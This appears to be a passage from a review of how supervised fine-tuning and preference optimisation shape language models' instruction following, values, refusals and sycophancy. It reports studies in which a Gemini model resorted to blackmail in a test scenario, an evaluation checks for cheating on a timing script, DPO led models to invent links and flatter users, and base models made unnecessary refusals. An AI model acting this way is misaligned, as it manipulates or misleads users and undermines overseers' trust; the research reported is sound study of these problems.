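If the base model needs only the right opening, a prompt should be able to provide it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 671-word prompt called URIAL, which contains a description of a good assistant and three example exchanges. Askell and colleagues' 2021 prompt was about seven times as long. The example responses in URIAL share a style: they engage with the question first, use numbered points where suitable, and end with a short summary. In one, the assistant gives a long, sympathetic refusal to a request for ways to torture a friend.

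GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its official chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of its official tuned version. Some of the gain comes from the choice of qualities, since the examples were written to display two of them, clarity and engagement. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

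*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models using MT-Bench. In this established test, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
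| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt matched the developer's tuned version on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. On the follow-up, it did worse than the tuned version for every model. Many of the tuned versions were trained with preference optimisation as well as SFT, so these gaps measure the effect of all post-training.

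To isolate the effect of SFT, Zhao and colleagues compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. With Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-answer scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher beyond that. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, although none of the examples contained one. Prompting with single exchanges made follow-up answers worse than the base model's answers with no examples. This was partly due to the choice of examples, since extending the three URIAL exchanges by one turn raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

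How tokens were sampled mattered almost as much as the examples. At temperature 0, with a penalty on repeated tokens, the Mistral-7B v0.2 base model scored about 6.5 on first answers without URIAL, compared with 7.0 with it. The tuned version scored well at every setting. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make good responses likely enough to appear even when sampling settings are poorly chosen, whereas a base model produces them only under favourable conditions.

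Zhao and colleagues also found that Min and colleagues' result about random labels does not extend to open-ended requests. When they paired each of six example answers with the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Removing the questions and keeping only the answers lowered the score only to 6.98, still above the 6.25 the model scored with no examples.

### Fine-tuning on responses alone

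Hewitt and colleagues found the same thing in training. They took the 1,030 LIMA examples, including the added conversations, and replaced every instruction with an empty string, keeping the markers for the start of the user's and assistant's turns. They then trained Llama 2 and an early OLMo model, both base models with 7 billion parameters, on the responses. The OLMo model's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

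A language model then compared each response to a new instruction with the response from the same base model after ordinary SFT, correcting for length. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean equal quality. Llama 2 trained on responses alone won 43.3 per cent of the time, while the untuned base model won 2.4 per cent. For OLMo the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways information about instructions might have leaked into the training. Replacing "user" and "assistant" in the markers with "A" and "B" lowered Llama 2's win rate only to 41.8 per cent. Nearly a tenth of the training responses began by restating the question, and rewriting those left OLMo's result almost unchanged.

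The training data contained nothing about which response belongs to which instruction, so the base model must already have had some of that information. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good response to the other instruction. This held for 80.4 per cent of pairs in the Llama 2 base model and 77.4 per cent in the tuned one. SFT had not improved the matching at all.

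A model can pass this test and still not follow instructions. Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe and assigns a probability of 0.99 to more requests of the same kind, 0.0099 to the recipe, and 0.0001 to a biography that would suit some other prompt. It ranks the recipe far above the biography but nearly always writes more requests. If training on responses alone made every assistant-like text a thousand times more likely relative to everything else, the probabilities would become about 0.90 for the recipe, 0.09 for more requests, and 0.01 for the biography.

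### Fine-tuning on one narrow task

If this account is right, the training data should at least need to include good responses to a range of requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on one kind of task at a time and then giving them general instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
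| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only to write Python explained them in ordinary prose. Narrow training mainly affected responses to requests that resembled the training data, but it sometimes showed elsewhere. A model trained on maths problems often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, the way its training data marked a solution. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the start of a chess game is so predictable that the model learns to open every response in the same few ways.

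These win rates are well below 43 per cent, so training on a broad set of responses does help. But a developer who fine-tunes a base model for one purpose may accidentally produce a general assistant, which may comply with requests nobody tested.

### A hand-written substitute for training

Since such different training sets have similar effects, the change that produces instruction following may be a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it down. They left the Llama 2 base model as it was and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small program:

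p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) again rescales the result. The program gives each token a score s, and p_rules is proportional to eˢ, so adding 1 to a token's score makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The program has three rules.

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily with length, reaching 15 at 250 tokens. By token 100 it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely as the base model alone would have it.
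2. Fifteen tokens have a fixed score. "I" has −5 and "should" −6, because base models tended to use such words to begin an unnecessary refusal. List markers, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks have +1.
3. Every token already used in the response has a score of −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth.

None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks. The combination won 24.4 per cent of comparisons with the model after ordinary SFT, about as many as the best narrow training. Removing the ending rule lowered the win rate to 10.4 per cent, removing the repetition rule lowered it to 14.3, and removing the fixed scores lowered it to 16.3.

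Much of what looks like an inability to follow instructions is therefore a failure to start in the right way, avoid repetition and stop. This agrees with how well Mistral's base model did once the sampling settings discouraged repetition. The experiment is also good evidence that part of the change is shallow. But 24.4 per cent is far from parity, and Hewitt and colleagues had adjusted the scores by hand on practice questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rest of the improvement from SFT has an equally simple description. A later section covers what SFT changes inside the network.

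### Where more examples keep helping

The evidence so far comes mostly from judges comparing responses to open-ended requests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers: school mathematics, coding, instructions with checkable requirements, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100 to 10,000 examples of each task, as far as the data allowed, and found that accuracy followed a power law,

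P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D the number of examples, and b a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve must flatten eventually, as accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it had not levelled off at 1,000 examples.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on either the LIMA data or 1,000 examples of the task itself. On the maths test GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7 per cent right and the maths-trained version 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, and preferred the LIMA version 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths-trained version 0.24 per cent. Responses can therefore get high preference ratings, the main evidence for the original hypothesis, for their style even when their answers are wrong.

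Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept declining up to the full 7,500 maths examples. They conclude that models improve their reasoning during post-training "or learn to apply it effectively", but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A base model may be able to solve a problem when it works in steps, yet rarely work that way when asked. As Liu and colleagues' tests showed, a change of prompt alone can move a base model's maths score by more than 30 points.

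*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes researchers as still divided over the best amount of SFT data. *LIMI* (2025) extends the case for small datasets to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Its model, trained on about 78 examples, scored about 57 per cent on a group of benchmarks, while a version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 coding examples scored 40.9 per cent. Success with a small dataset shows less about pretraining when the model has already had post-training, as the released GLM-4.5 had, than when it is a base model. The number of examples may also be the wrong measure. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) found that results depended strongly on how broad a dataset is and how much information its examples contain. That would help explain why 52,000 examples improved LLaMA less than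 1,000 carefully selected ones.

### Teaching new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. For example, the direct question about one event was who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the other was who that artist's father is. They then used the direct questions and their answers to fine-tune the base model and a version that already had SFT on older multi-hop questions.

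| Model | Direct questions, before | Direct questions, after | Multi-hop questions, before | Multi-hop questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| With earlier SFT on multi-hop questions | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

SFT can evidently add facts, so the claim that it adds no knowledge is false if it means SFT never can. The multi-hop columns are better evidence of this than the direct questions, which were in the training data, so a model could answer them from memory. Many multi-hop answers were still wrong, often because the model had invented details of the event.

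The "before" columns, however, show that the earlier SFT raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8 to 32 per cent, even though it contained nothing about these events. The model must have been making better use of what it already knew, or guessing better. A round of SFT can add information or mostly bring out what the model already has, and a test score alone doesn't show which has happened.

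### Measuring the change by program length

Some of this disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

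One version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, a pretrained model reduces a very long program to a short one. For example, a program that solved school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. With a good base model, it might consist of a prompt and a few lines of code.

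The earlier experiments are different ways of writing such a program. The program can contain a compressed set of examples and fine-tune the model on them, as LIMA did. It can instead contain a small set of additional weights or a prompt like URIAL. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all three approaches on mathematics, translation and instruction following, with SmolLM3 and two sizes of OLMo 3. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Reaching the best scores with the pretrained checkpoints could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores with the post-trained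 checkpoints.

The result is compatible with both sides. A few kilobytes can produce much of a pretrained model's improvement, but the last part can take thousands of times more, and that is where Raghavendra and colleagues found their rising curves. However, the restated hypothesis claims less than the original. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no length above which a change would stop being superficial, and their measure does not separate style from skill, since a short program might supply either. The choice of models also matters, because OLMo 3's mid-training includes instruction data, so its released base model may need a shorter program than one trained on ordinary text alone.

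A thousand examples can teach a model the manner of an assistant, and much of that change can be described simply. Correct answers on harder tasks need more data, and fine-tuning can add facts, though not reliably. Whether fine-tuning can also create abilities is unsettled, and the question comes up again with reinforcement learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, and cites LIMA in support, but the evidence does not justify a claim that strong. Most of the evidence on these points comes from open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

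### Faults that fine-tuning introduces or leaves in place

SFT can also make a model worse. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that it had, while the official tuned version said it had not. They also cite larger losses that Yizhong Wang and colleagues measured in 2023. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one instruction dataset lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. Fine-tuning the same base model on a dataset of conventional language tasks lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. Some of this may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost ability, because a model that learns to give very short answers will do badly on problems that require written working. SFT can also narrow the variety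 of a model's answers, as a later section describes.

SFT does not reliably stop a model from repeating itself. Base models loop easily, which is why both the three-rule program and URIAL's sampling settings penalise repeated tokens. The SFT loss does little to correct this directly, because it scores the model only on finished, well-written responses. The model is never trained to recover from its own loops, and the loss has no term that penalises them.

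Preference optimisation can supply that contrast. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, built on an earlier family called K2 Horizon. The K2 Horizon developers gave their smaller models a short stage of final token preference optimisation (FTPO) to remove runaway repetition. FTPO compares candidates for a single next token instead of whole responses, so it can act where a loop begins. The Jais 3 team runs FTPO on its models immediately after SFT and before RLVR. Any loops at that point may not come only from SFT, because each Jais 3 model began as a finished K2 Horizon assistant and then went through more pretraining on Arabic and English text. The team has released the checkpoints from every stage, so other researchers can measure how often each one loops.

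## Which stage sets a model's expressed values and refusals?

A model expresses values when it argues for or against immigration, declines to take a side, or refuses a request. Researchers who tracked such responses across training checkpoints found that SFT usually changes them the most. Preference optimisation on commonly used datasets changes a model's opinions less, but in several open models it weakened refusals that SFT had introduced.

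### The intended division of labour

Developers generally use demonstrations to teach a model the form of an answer, and preferences to make the better of two answers more likely. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a small language model, explains that a writing prompt has no single best response, so comparisons suit it better than one text to imitate. For safety, the report explains that the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response shows the model which categories of request to refuse.

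Anthropic's early assistants relied heavily on human preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers talk to models and choose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations, the workers wanted help and chose the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as rejected. A reward model fitted to both sets of choices then guided reinforcement learning. The starting model for this training had gone through Askell and colleagues' context distillation rather than SFT on written demonstrations. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, because a model can avoid harm by refusing everything, which makes it unhelpful.

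Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published later that year, replaced the human judgements of harm with a list of written principles. The model drafted a response to a harmful request, criticised the draft using one of the principles, and rewrote it. SFT then trained the model on the rewritten responses. Next, a model used the principles to choose the better response in each pair, and those choices supplied the reward for harmlessness in reinforcement learning. Both stages therefore trained the model to respond to harmful requests, so their roles were never strictly separate.

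### Measuring a change in values

Bhatia and colleagues treat a model's values as the positions it takes on questions that call for judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, rather than questions of fact, such as the current rate of immigration. They started with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier study, reworded them as questions and discarded the factual ones. They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion, climate action, the death penalty and religion.

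At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then gave the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The average over a topic T is v(T)ₛ, the share of probability on stance s. Two quantities describe how it changes over a training stage:

- Drift magnitude is v(T)ₛ at the end of the stage minus v(T)ₛ at the start.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before v(T)ₛ comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

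If the share of neutral responses on abortion rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and came this close to its peak after 100 of 1,000 training steps, the drift magnitude would be 0.3 and the drift time would be 0.1.

The labels seem reliable. Manual checks of 100 responses agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93 per cent of 25,000 cases. But the labels are coarse, because "neutral" covers both a response that sets out both sides and a refusal to discuss the subject.

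### SFT changes stances early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on each of two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of instructions and responses that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from a small set of human-written examples.

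Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps, or roughly 8 per cent of the run, so the change may have come sooner. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

These results follow the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to improve general instruction following, not to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues also examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 per cent were refusals rather than balanced answers.

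Some of the earliest change may come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, since its raw continuations don't reliably show a stance. Learning to answer questions cannot explain why the same base model adopted different stances when trained on different datasets.

### Ordinary preference data changes stances less

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two common preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains model responses with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's helpful and harmless training. They used PPO, DPO and a third algorithm, SimPO, which maximises

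log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO has no frozen reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and pushes the preferred one ahead by a margin γ.

On UltraFeedback, the supportive share on abortion rose by 0.05 with PPO, 0.07 with DPO and 0.11 with SimPO. On climate action, it rose by 0.20, 0.01 and 0.27 respectively. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference optimisation as "minimal to no value drift". That fits many of their results, but SimPO's 0.27 rise on climate action is not far below the 0.38 they present as a large effect of SFT.

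They attribute the smaller changes to the preference pairs. For each relevant pair, they measured the distance between the stance probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. With probabilities in the order support, neutral, oppose, responses at (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) are 0.14 apart, while full support and full opposition are 1.41 apart. In most pairs in both datasets, the two responses were close in stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the comparisons provided little training signal in favour of one stance.

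Stances still moved somewhat, mostly from neutral to supportive, possibly because raters prefer full, engaged answers. A model that learns to give such answers will refuse less often, and a smaller share of its responses will be neutral, even if no rater cared which opinion it expressed.

### Preference pairs that differ in values

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts on the same 11 topics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. The researchers made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive response labelled as preferred and one with the labels reversed. The table gives the change in the share of the preferred stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

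| Topic | Support preferred: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Opposition preferred: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Climate action | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference optimisation can therefore override the stances that SFT established, at least with DPO and pairs of responses that clearly disagree. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO readily strengthens a stance the SFT model already tends to express, but moves the model only part of the way towards one it doesn't. Their results for Qwen3-4B on climate action fit this well, with support rising by 0.37 under one set of labels and opposition by only 0.08 under the other. The Llama results in the table fit less well, since the model moved further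 towards opposition than towards support on three of the four topics.

The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. The KL penalty accounts for some of PPO's small effect, since weakening it allowed larger changes. SimPO's training signal fades once the preferred response is ahead by the margin. But the researchers trained DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for the other two, which could account for much of its larger effect. In another reported run, PPO did shift the model's stance, raising opposition to climate action by 0.42. PPO also depends on a reward model, which can have its own value biases, as a later section describes.

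### Gemini with and without the later stages

All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal update from the company's interpretability team, reports a similar comparison on two commercial models. The team applied only SFT, on Gemini's own data mix, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions.

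| Material | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Single prompts that pose an ethical dilemma for an AI | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
| Harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful | Unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals |
| A program to speed up, with a timing script the model may not edit | Cheating |
| 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio | Various behaviours in the model's reasoning and responses |

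The SFT-only and production versions scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together, rather than reinforcement learning, seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits.

The team cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini, and that many of the behaviours its automated raters flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. A reader pointed out beneath the post that the comparison also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case the result reflects one company's recipe rather than a limit on what the later stages can do. Other developers have seen reinforcement learning produce misconduct, which a later section covers.

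### Why filtering the SFT data often fails

When SFT causes an unwanted trait, removing the examples that show it and retraining works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

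The researchers paired the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data with responses from different sources. In separate runs, they trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on OLMo 3's original responses and on new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not after training on the original ones. Across the three new sets of responses, the trained model's scores rose and fell with those of the model that wrote the responses.

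Distress followed another pattern. It declined when the prompts changed from Gemini's to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

The team then changed the data for small groups of prompts. For the doubts about the date, they chose 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose 540 prompts where either response involved role-play.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
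|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Present |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Almost unchanged |

Replacing a response gives the model something else to imitate. If the example is only removed, the model seems to behave in a way consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses. The team could not tell whether the model infers a whole character from the data or generalises from milder examples that the filters missed. They ruled out another explanation, that a model picks up traits from unrelated data because it started with the same weights as its teacher, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started with different weights.

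Blackmail was especially easy to introduce. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused was enough to raise the blackmail rate, although these made up less than 1 per cent of the data. The OLMo model is an imperfect control for this trait because it may be too weak to identify the opportunity for blackmail in the scenario.

### Earlier reinforcement learning inside SFT data

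These experiments complicate the claim that SFT sets a model's values, because the models that write SFT responses have often already been trained with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Both datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used for SFT came from OpenAI models trained this way. When a Llama model learns GPT-3.5's habit of refusing to discuss immigration through SFT, OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-3.5 probably produced that habit. Google DeepMind concludes from its follow-up that once a developer has given a teacher model some behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass that behaviour on to later models through SFT.

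The same process could explain why the SFT-only version of Gemini behaved so much like the production version. If earlier Gemini models wrote much of the SFT data, both versions would show the effects of those models' reinforcement learning. Omitting reinforcement learning from one model would then change little, although omitting it from every generation might change a great deal. A fairer test would use demonstrations from people or from a model with no preference training, but neither group of researchers ran one.

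### When preference training weakens refusals

Refusals may be easier to disturb than opinions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that refusal training can mainly affect the first few words of a reply.

OLMo 2 provides the clearest case of a later stage undoing an earlier one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 120 harmful requests selected from a public collection of real conversations. GPT-5-mini scored 100 responses to each request from each checkpoint. The DPO checkpoint gave harmful responses much more often than the SFT checkpoint, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Refusals weakened only for certain kinds of request, and both checkpoints still refused others.

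The researchers traced the change to individual preference pairs by comparing two kinds of vector. They gave the SFT checkpoint a harmful request with the DPO model's response, then the same request with its own response, and averaged the network's internal activations over each. The difference between the two averages, taken over 150 requests, is a vector b that represents the change in behaviour. For each preference pair i, the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one give a vector dᵢ. The pair's score is the cosine similarity

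(b · dᵢ) / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

which is near 1 when the pair pushes the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed, and near −1 when it pushes the opposite way. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a request for sexual or insulting material and the rejected one declined.

A high score alone doesn't prove that a pair caused anything, so the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

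| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful responses | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or unnecessary refusal |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs | 78% | A small loss in mathematics |
| Leave out data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated it | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

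Filtering worked here, although it had failed on Gemini's SFT data. The models' starting points probably explain some of the difference. The OLMo 2 model already refused before DPO began, so it could keep refusing once fewer pairs pushed it towards compliance. A base model entering SFT has no established refusal behaviour to preserve.

### Why preference data favours compliance

Few developers would set out to weaken refusals, but preference labels reward everything that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a further study from Goodfire, express this by dividing the reward into separate traits. The ideal result of preference optimisation becomes

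log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

where cᵢ(x, y) measures how far response y shows trait i, and K(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose one trait is readiness to comply, with a score of 0.9 for a compliant response and 0.3 for a refusal. At β = 0.5, this trait alone makes compliance nine times as likely relative to refusal as it was before.

The way developers collect preferences can easily introduce such a trait. The ratings behind the Tülu 3 preference data, for instance, covered helpfulness and instruction-following but not harmlessness, so a refusal will tend to score lower on both even when refusing is right.

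Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same research, reports that DPO on either the Tülu 3 data or Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3, improved general performance but also made models more likely to comply with some harmful requests. It says the case studies used Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the Allen Institute's own description of the work (Ai2, 2026) presents the affected model as OLMo. In both accounts, the preference data is the institute's own. The OLMo 2 result therefore seems not to be specific to one checkpoint, though most of the evidence still comes from one developer's datasets.

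Goodfire could predict most of these changes before training. The researchers passed the preference pairs through the model, noted which internal features distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, and used the differences to forecast what DPO would strengthen. The forecasts accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). The method also revealed effects that nobody had thought to test for. After DPO, models answered sensitive questions with many more links, nearly all of them invented, and praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, a form of sycophancy. Correcting the data or the training signal restored the refusals and kept most of the gain in performance, but only partly removed the invented links.

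To check the method against a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote examples for 5 per cent of the prompts so that the preferred responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects. They had to add goblins to the SFT data as well as the preference pairs, because preference optimisation can hardly strengthen a behaviour that the SFT model almost never shows. SFT therefore limits which behaviours the next stage can strengthen, even where preferences decide the final balance.

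### Opinions and refusals in OLMo 3

*where do llm values come from*, a study of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model, complicates the findings of Bhatia and colleagues. It uses 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model judges how strongly the response favours each value, and the study treats each question as a match between the two. It then fits a score to each value from these matches, using the formula that reward models use for responses, and ranks the values at every checkpoint.

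The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during the earlier reasoning SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model gave more weight to values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, but DPO partly reversed this.

Bhatia and colleagues' results would not lead us to expect such a large effect from DPO, but the studies measure different things. A model can express many of the 265 values by refusing, and in many of the 12 commercial models studied, the ranking of values correlated strongly with refusal. A model's ranking can therefore change considerably as it becomes more compliant, even if the opinions it expresses about immigration stay the same. The studies are compatible if ordinary preference data makes refusals less common but leaves opinions mostly unchanged. The fall in neutral responses that Bhatia and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback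 would also fit this explanation.

The effect of a preference pair also depends on what the model would have written by itself. Training the OLMo 3 SFT model on Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness comparisons made it less safe, although the preferred response in a pair was generally safer than the rejected one. The researchers explain that the preferred responses were still far more harmful than the model's own. *Index SLM Technical Report* compared human-written refusals with refusals that its SFT model produced under a special system prompt, and chose the model's refusals as the preferred responses. These are presumably closer to what the model would write anyway.

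How much DPO lowers a model's refusal rate can also depend on training before SFT. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on web text late in pretraining and the other on safety-related text. The two versions refused about equally often at matched SFT checkpoints. DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points in the web version and 6.8 in the safety version. With a lower learning rate, the two versions ended up close together.

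## At which stage do models begin to give way to the user?

If a model drops its position as soon as a user disagrees, and the user has offered no new evidence, the model is being sycophantic. Researchers have measured sycophancy at hundreds of training checkpoints but disagree about which stage produces it, largely because they use the word for several behaviours. Many base models already lean towards a claim in the prompt, but how readily a model gives up an answer it has stated depends more on post-training, including which models wrote the responses in the preference data.

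### The usual explanation and the early evidence against it

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement, so training on their preferences rewards it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also found that, in the company's helpful and harmless comparison data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

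There was already evidence against this explanation. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had found that large pretrained models agreed with opinions the user stated, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and later, conflicting results. Researchers at Google saw the same agreement in their larger base models, and instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such agreement.

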